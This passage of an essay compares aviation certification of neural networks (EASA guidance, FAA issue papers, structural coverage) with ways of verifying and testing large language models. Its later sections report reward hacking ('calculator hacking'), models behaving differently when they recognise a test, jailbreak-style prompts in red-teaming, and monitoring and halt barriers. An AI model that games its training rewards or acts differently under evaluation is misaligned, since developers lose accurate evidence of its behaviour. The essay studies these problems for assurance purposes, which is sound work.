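The number 22.2 is 32 × ln 2. For one of the small collision-avoidance networks, with about 13,000 weights, it takes about 58 million examples to reduce the last term to five percentage points. A photograph classifier with 138 million weights would need more than 600 billion. Sharper bounds exist, but a separate test set avoids the dependence on network size. About 600 random examples not used in training give the same margin at a risk of 5 per cent. Either way, the limit applies to an average over all inputs, so it could be met even if an alarm never worked on one flight.

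Christensen and colleagues, who match their Safety Nets to EASA's objectives, note that EASA wants evidence of stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain, including rare combinations of conditions. This makes the robustness objectives hard to meet. A verifier can provide such evidence for some controllers that take only a few inputs, but the available proofs for image networks cover only tiny regions around chosen images.

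EXP-02 comes closest to Aim 2, but it relies on the least developed methods. EASA lists techniques such as heat maps and images that strongly activate particular neurons, but calls them illustrative and expects better ones from research. In the runway study, heat maps helped experts with single images but not with groups of images. EASA also acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make a neural network's inner workings transparent enough.

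Monitoring is meant to contain unintended behaviour rather than find it beforehand. Cofer described a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a manoeuvre. A separate program predicted where each manoeuvre would lead and chose between them, and the trials included a deliberately defective network. This approach can work if a conventional program can judge the network's output. A monitor that only checks whether inputs lie within the declared domain would not react to flight 417, an ordinary flight in ordinary conditions.

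EASA does not yet trust this evidence for the most critical functions, which are those at levels A and B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept no networks at those levels, and at lower levels only networks trained in advance on labelled examples.

### What the research projects added

EASA has sponsored work on how applicants could meet these objectives in practice, including ForMuLA, a formal methods project with Collins Aerospace that reported in April 2023. The project reviewed the available verifiers, matched uses of formal methods to EASA's objectives and proposed them as a means of compliance. Its practical trial used the component-life prediction task that is also a competition benchmark, and checked stability, robustness and monotonicity. The project demonstrated proofs of selected properties, which serve Aim 1, but did not establish how an applicant would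 account for everything else the network does.

However, formal methods have exposed behaviour that engineers did not want. According to Cofer, the verifier Marabou proved that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turns the aircraft away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, as expected. Marabou also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which Cofer labelled unintended behaviour. The engineers could find this only because they had thought to check what happens with oncoming intruders.

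A larger project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked for ways to guarantee that a network generalises, that its data is complete and representative, and that the network and its training are robust. According to EASA, the project assessed methods and tools on complex aviation examples and proposed a general development pipeline that puts the W-shaped process into practice. This gives applicants a more concrete procedure for showing good performance, but only within the declared domain. Of the three guarantees, only the one about data could reveal a missing requirement.

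### Issue 3 and the coming rules

EASA published a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to symbolic AI, and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog's summary of the new issue's opening chapters, describes two ideas that bear on coverage. The first is to treat the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Where engineers cannot trace an output to a requirement, they would show that it occurred within the conditions for which they built the system. This is much weaker than tracing, because a silent alarm on flight 417 also occurs within those conditions. The second is to give credit for safety benefits, so that a system that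 demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. That may be sensible, but it reduces the evidence an applicant has to provide without replacing it.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are not yet in place. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular fields of aviation. In the meantime, EASA applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions.

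### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA began formal work on the subject in about 2022 and starts from individual applications. An applicant proposes a network for a particular job and follows the existing rules wherever they fit. Where they don't, the applicant and the FAA agree on what evidence is needed and record it in an issue paper. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends going further by developing new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

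In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained network. It expects applicants to write requirements based on them and to show that the deployed system meets these:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Aim 1 |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside and outside its operational design domain | Aim 1, and part of Aim 2 |
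| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Aim 1 |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Aim 1 |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes after a small change in the input | Aim 1, and a little of Aim 2 |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers the valid values of the inputs | Both |

In the second row, Bezzecchi and colleagues report an odd FAA definition that counts any output inside the domain as intended behaviour and any output outside it as unintended. By this definition, the alarm's silence on flight 417 is intended behaviour. It would count as an error only if the data included that flight with the right answer.

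Data completeness could supply the missing example. If the flight number is an input, the data has to cover both of its values, and someone has to decide what the alarm should do on flight 417. The data would also have to cover combinations of values, because the fault appears in only one combination of the four inputs. A developer can cover every combination for the alarm, but a camera image has too many possible combinations of pixel values to cover.

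### The Collins approval

The best-documented result of the FAA's approach is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. It suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. The function is at level D because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins and the FAA chose it so they could work out what evidence a network needs without putting flights at much risk.

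Collins submitted a paper that described:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data, how Collins had collected it, and the training procedure;
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA accepted this kind of evidence as a means of compliance in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. It made no allowance for the network being only one component of a larger piece of software.

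This is a precedent for certifying a network, but a weak one for replacing structural coverage. Level D does not require structural coverage even for conventional software, so Collins and the FAA never had to decide what could replace it. In 2023, Cofer had described level D evidence as treating the software as a black box, with tests against requirements and "nothing related to unintended function". The agreed evidence serves Aim 1. Collins also had the unusual advantage of an existing algorithm for the same job, whose answers could be compared with the network's.

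### A runway-sign reader, objective by objective

A camera network has no such algorithm to fall back on. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel worked through the DO-178C objectives for a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in pictures from a taxiing aircraft. They considered three uses of the same network: reading signs aloud to the pilot (level D), braking automatically at a "do not enter" sign (level C), and steering an autonomous aircraft (level B or A).

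The requirements for the network include finding signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, in normal light and clear visibility, within 100 milliseconds, and detecting more than 95 per cent of them. Dmitriev and colleagues generated 500 labelled pictures with a flight simulator and set 30 per cent aside for testing. They added about 50 real pictures, taken from sources such as cockpit videos on YouTube. For level D, the core of the argument is:

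| DO-178C objective | Evidence | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements are accurate and consistent | Colleagues review the written requirements and the training pictures, which count as requirements too | Preparation for both |
| The code complies with the requirements | Tests on simulated and real pictures | Aim 1 |
| The code is robust | Tests in poor light and visibility, and on objects with text that are not signs | Aim 1 |
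| Tests cover every requirement | Test pictures sorted into folders named after requirements, and a review of the folders | Aim 1 |

The network detected over 99 per cent of the signs in the combined test pictures, and Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet all the necessary level D objectives. The structure of their argument is convincing, but the numbers are only an illustration. Even a perfect score on 50 random pictures with one sign each would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which is above the permitted 5 per cent. They also studied the failures on the simulated test pictures and improved the data and the network until it passed, so those pictures were no longer an independent test.

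One requirement defines "precision" as the number of correct detections divided by the number of real signs, which most researchers call recall. False detections therefore don't lower the score, and this gap matters for Aim 2. The robustness tests penalise false detections in pictures without a sign, but they could miss one in a picture that also contains a real sign.

For level C and above, Dmitriev and colleagues name structural coverage and the verification of low-level requirements among the objectives that cause problems. They were evaluating four ways around them:

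- Use two dissimilar components side by side, so that each needs only level D. This fails if both have learned the same mistake from the same data.
- Measure neuron coverage, which they say needs further analysis. The experiments on adversarial examples and backdoors since then give little reason to rely on it.
- Test many randomly generated scenarios, which yields more evidence for Aim 1.
- Raise an alert in flight when neurons leave the ranges recorded on normal inputs, which detects unfamiliar inputs but not wrong answers to familiar ones.

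### The joint standard

The standard that EUROCAE and SAE International are writing together, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, also goes no higher than level C. It is meant to do for neural networks what DO-178C does for conventional software, and to give both authorities one process to accept. The first version covers networks that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, in functions that a safety assessment places at level C or D.

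DO-178C remains in force for the software that runs the network, so developers will still measure statement coverage of the inference code at level C. They will rely on learning assurance for what the network has learned. An outline that Cofer presented in 2023 divided showing "absence of unintended behavior" into three parts: generalisation between the training examples, stability around them, and robustness near the edge of the operational design domain. All three compare the network with behaviour already specified. They therefore extend the evidence for Aim 1 to more inputs, whereas structural coverage could reveal a branch with no corresponding requirement.

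The standard is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation to the FAA, reported that the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, planned a second ballot for March 2026 and aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and the group's next meeting on 7 December 2026. Worked examples of how to use the standard should follow in June 2027.

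Publishing the standard won't guarantee that authorities accept it. EASA has mainly worried about whether it would arrive in time for its rules. The FAA objects that the standard focuses on the development process and includes too little about the finished network. That objection has some force here, because a record of careful data collection and training, unlike structural coverage, is not evidence about the finished product.

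The committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. In 2023, Cofer suggested that simple networks with a few numerical inputs that have known limits could go as high as level A. Developers would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. This is the most direct substitute for coverage that anyone in the process has proposed, and it is plausible for a function like choosing a cruising altitude. Cofer excluded networks that work on images, for which aviation has the fewest alternatives.

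## How much of this carries over to large language models?

Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, are neural networks that read a text and give a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete.

Size is one obstacle to verifying a large language model. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition share the basic design of language models but have only about 70,000 parameters, and even the winning tool often failed on them. Llama 3.3, an open language model, has 70 billion parameters, a million times as many. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the usual verification methods still work only on small networks, but predicts that proofs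 of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

The other obstacle is the specification. A proof needs a description of the inputs it covers, and a limit on length is a poor one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to try every one in the worst case. The set of inputs therefore needs some structure that a verifier can exploit. Describing the right outputs is at least as hard. Writing "do not help anyone build a weapon" as a formula over tokens is no easier than defining "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

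The other substitutes don't make up for this. Neuron coverage on transformers barely separates errors from harmless changes, and backdoor detection in language models is still unsolved.

### A proof about sentences

The competition's safeNLP benchmark shows what verifiers can currently prove about language. It doesn't involve a chatbot but two small classifiers that could screen the messages a chatbot receives. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries that might lead to harmful advice. Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmark's designers produced the specifications:

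1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate variants with the same meaning by changing letters or words, or by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert the variants into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, does this, and each list here has 30 numbers.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all these points, and ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in it.

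Each classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The winning verifier settled all 1,080 specifications, mostly with counterexamples.

These results concern boxes of numbers, and the points in a box do not necessarily correspond to sentences with the same meaning. Suppose each sentence were represented by only two numbers, and the variants of one question lay at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (0, 1), which might represent a sentence with a different meaning or no sentence at all. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and the known variants account for only a few points in it. A counterexample may therefore be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, so it is not necessarily a sentence that the classifier gets wrong.

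The proofs have the opposite weakness, because they apply only inside the box, and a rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside it. They also don't cover how Sentence-BERT determines each sentence's position in the embedding space. The proofs provide limited evidence for Aim 1 and none for Aim 2.

### One layer at a time

Verifiers can also examine parts of a real language model. Researchers often study a layer through a replacement network, a second network trained to imitate the layer using a small number of active features. Each feature has a readable label, such as "cultivating a pathogen". This is relevant to Aim 2 because an auditor could search the active features for behaviour that nobody asked for.

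Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that such readings are fragile. In their example, replacing words in a request with synonyms changed the main features from the "pathogen" sense of "culture" to the "workplace" sense, although the request meant the same. They then used a verifier to bound how far a replacement network can differ from the layer it imitates under such substitutions. For an early layer of GPT-2, a 2019 model, the possible difference was about as large as the changes the synonyms caused in the model itself, and the results were worse for later layers.

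Retraining one replacement network for verification cut the proved limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest. This is partly because the model itself is sensitive to small changes in wording. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its most likely next token 21 per cent of the time.

No verifier could carry the set of inputs through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff built a new set at each layer from examples. The proofs for separate layers therefore don't combine into a proof about the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtains certified limits on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, but only for the model's first two layers.

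### Proofs built on an explanation

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it works without checking every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested this idea on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can run them all.

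The networks turned out to use a simple method. Each pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. The largest number therefore dominates the answer. A shorter proof can check these two steps separately and assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
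|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the parts separately | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less work than the first and gives up less than five percentage points. Reducing the work by another factor of 16 gives up 25 points. The networks follow the explanation only approximately, and their deviations from it look like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of noise from different parts.

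*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that, for networks trained to combine mathematical operations such as permutations, a better explanation of how the network works gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs.

The errors become a bigger problem in deeper models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tried to automate the approach for a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. In its method, the possible error grows from layer to layer like this:

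error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the most it can magnify a difference. If K were 3 and every layer added 0.01, the bound would be 0.04 after two layers and about 295 after ten. For the story model, the method gave useful bounds only for certain single layers, not for the whole model.

For Aim 1, even the 95.31 per cent bound allows wrong answers on almost 790,000 inputs, and an exception like flight 417 could be one of them. Compact proofs are more interesting for Aim 2, because the gap between proved and measured accuracy indicates how much of the network's behaviour the explanation fails to account for, much as a coverage report points to unexplained code. So far, this has worked only for networks far simpler than a chatbot.

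### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

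The proof may concern probabilities, for example by bounding the chance of a harmful outcome. The closed-loop check of the vertical collision-avoidance system is a small example of this structure. Its world model describes the aircraft and the pilot, and its specification is vertical separation.

In an essay from the same year, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objected that a proof about the physical world can be no better than the model behind it. The dangers people fear most, such as an engineered virus, involve bodies and societies too complex to model in enough detail. Nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough either.

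Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to a model, but argue that the model can include uncertainty and that experts can examine its assumptions, which they cannot do with billions of weights. This is a good answer for a narrow task with well-understood physics. It is less convincing for a general chatbot. Even the collision-avoidance result depended on how one pilot responded, and a chatbot's effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers.

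Another objection is that such proofs would take too long to find. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI could search for them, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Events since then support this argument, but don't show where a world model or a safety specification for a chatbot would come from.

### Checking the output instead of the model

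In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents wrote the computer-checked one in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A proof checker examined every step the agents produced, so nobody had to prove anything about the agents themselves. People only had to check that the formal definitions and the final statement were the intended ones.

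The same division of labour works for software. In *ConVer* (2026), a language model suggests what each function in a program requires and guarantees, and which conditions stay true throughout each loop. The verifier ESBMC, which gave no wrong answers in the tests by Manino and colleagues, then tries to complete the proof. On 24 difficult programs, the share that reached a result rose from 42 per cent with ESBMC alone to 62 per cent with suggestions from the best of three models. On another 11 programs, the models succeeded with six or seven. Stronger models did better on the difficult set, and all three were fairly small, so current leading models may well do better still.

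If a language model writes the program for the landing-gear alarm, engineers can check it like any other code. They can prove that the alarm sounds exactly when required, which would expose an exception for flight 417. They can also run requirements-based tests and measure MC/DC. Both aims are then achievable for the program, whatever the model has learned.

This depends on having a complete requirement for the output. Most chatbot requests, such as those for advice about a symptom or help with a difficult letter, have no requirement that a program could check.

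### Bounds for a single prompt

A weaker kind of output check replaces a full specification with a program that accepts or rejects an answer, for example by looking for known patterns of insecure code. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate how likely a model is to give an acceptable answer to one prompt:

1. Start with an empty answer and get the model's probability for every possible next token.
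2. Extend the most probable unfinished answer by one token, and repeat.
3. When an answer is complete, run the checking program on it and record its probability as acceptable or unacceptable.
4. Stop when every unfinished answer is improbable enough, or when the computing budget runs out.

If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.7 and the unacceptable ones 0.2, the chance of an acceptable answer lies between 0.7 and 0.8. These limits are proved, not estimated from a sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves only a lower limit on the chance of a harmful answer, which can show that a model is unsafe but cannot show that it is safe.

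Wadhwa and colleagues applied their method to 300 prompts per task, most of which wrapped a request in instructions designed to provoke a bad answer. They called a prompt safe if the chance of an acceptable answer was at least 90 per cent and risky if it was lower. Some of the results:

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
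| Gemma 3 12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes, so the main obstacle is now the length of the answer rather than the number of parameters. Wadhwa and colleagues stopped these answers at 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, because the number of possible continuations grows too fast. A "safe" prompt could still produce an unacceptable answer one time in ten.

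The method gives strong evidence for Aim 1, but only for one prompt and only to the extent that the checking program is correct. It can't reveal kinds of behaviour the program doesn't check for.

### Estimating rare failures

Developers mostly test language models by having people or other models try to provoke bad answers. This can disprove the claim that a model always refuses a certain kind of request, and a surprising answer can expose a missing requirement. It reveals little about how often the model will fail in use, and a few trials per request can be misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model complied with 1.6 per cent of them when it answered each request once, but complied at least once with 74 per cent when it answered each 10,000 times.

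To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal values so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimate = average over all answers of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered one)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model once in ten, with each harmful answer 1,000 times as likely in the altered model. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful answer. The estimated rate for the original model is therefore 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing any harmful answer.

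Each of these estimates applies to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of the bad behaviour by several orders of magnitude, so developers also need to know about requests they haven't tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of requests to forecast the highest probability in a larger set. They measure how likely each sampled request is to produce the bad behaviour, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to the larger set.

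On this curve, log(1/p) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, where p is the probability that the worst of n requests succeeds. Suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more such reductions give about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000, or a success rate of roughly one in 60. The basic statistical bound uses only the number of tests without a failure, while this method also uses how close each test came to failing.

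When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of forecasting the risk from the worst request, the forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier than judging whole answers. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones, but people who want to misuse a model have a strong incentive to try new kinds of requests.

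All this is evidence for Aim 1. It can show that a failure is rare or will become common at scale, but only after someone has specified the failure.

### Looking for behaviour nobody listed

OpenAI has tried a method that also addresses Aim 2. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. One automated system looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another counts the known kinds to forecast how common they will be after release.

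The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. For the types of forbidden content where a comparison was possible, it was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests using deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

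The search for new behaviour is closer to what structural coverage does. In a retrospective test, it would have revealed "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers), before the release of GPT-5.1. The forecast of how common the same behaviour would be in GPT-5.4 was much too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies compared with an actual figure of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, especially in the tools the model can use.

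Realistic conversations also help because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, a problem ordinary software rarely has. Good test results may therefore not carry over to real use. In the simulation, models showed signs of taking the conversation for a test about as often as they did in real conversations.

The method still covers only what people have already asked, whereas a coverage report would show a branch for flight 417 even if that flight never took place. The study excluded business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files, and the researchers expected to detect new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about three replies per 100,000. A behaviour ten times rarer would still appear about 3,000 times in a billion replies.

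### Requirements in prose

Testers can call a behaviour unintended only if someone has stated what the developers intended. For chatbots, the nearest thing to a requirements document is a public description of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Testers can do requirements-based testing, which serves Aim 1, by choosing a passage, writing prompts it applies to and judging the answers. But the judge is a person or another model, and two judges may interpret the same passage differently.

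These documents are becoming less like a software specification. When OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, it based the guidance on five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, and removed much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This may well produce better behaviour, since broad values apply to situations that no list of rules would include. However, under DO-333, requirements must specify an output for every input. "Minimise harm" applies to almost every input but rarely determines the output, so an auditor can use it to object to a strange behaviour but not to show that no others remain.

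### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases for its models and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A safety case can combine test results, estimates of rare failures and monitoring, and developers must state their assumptions in it, as DO-333 requires for proofs.

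The argument is only as strong as its evidence, so if the tests cover only known kinds of failure, the case for Aim 1 does too. For Aim 2, developers can argue that unknown behaviour would do little damage, rather than that there is none. OpenAI says it trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Engineers can test those barriers against written requirements, and structural coverage still works for the software that enforces them because it is ordinary code. The argument becomes harder to make after release, when the model has to answer the public and use outside tools.
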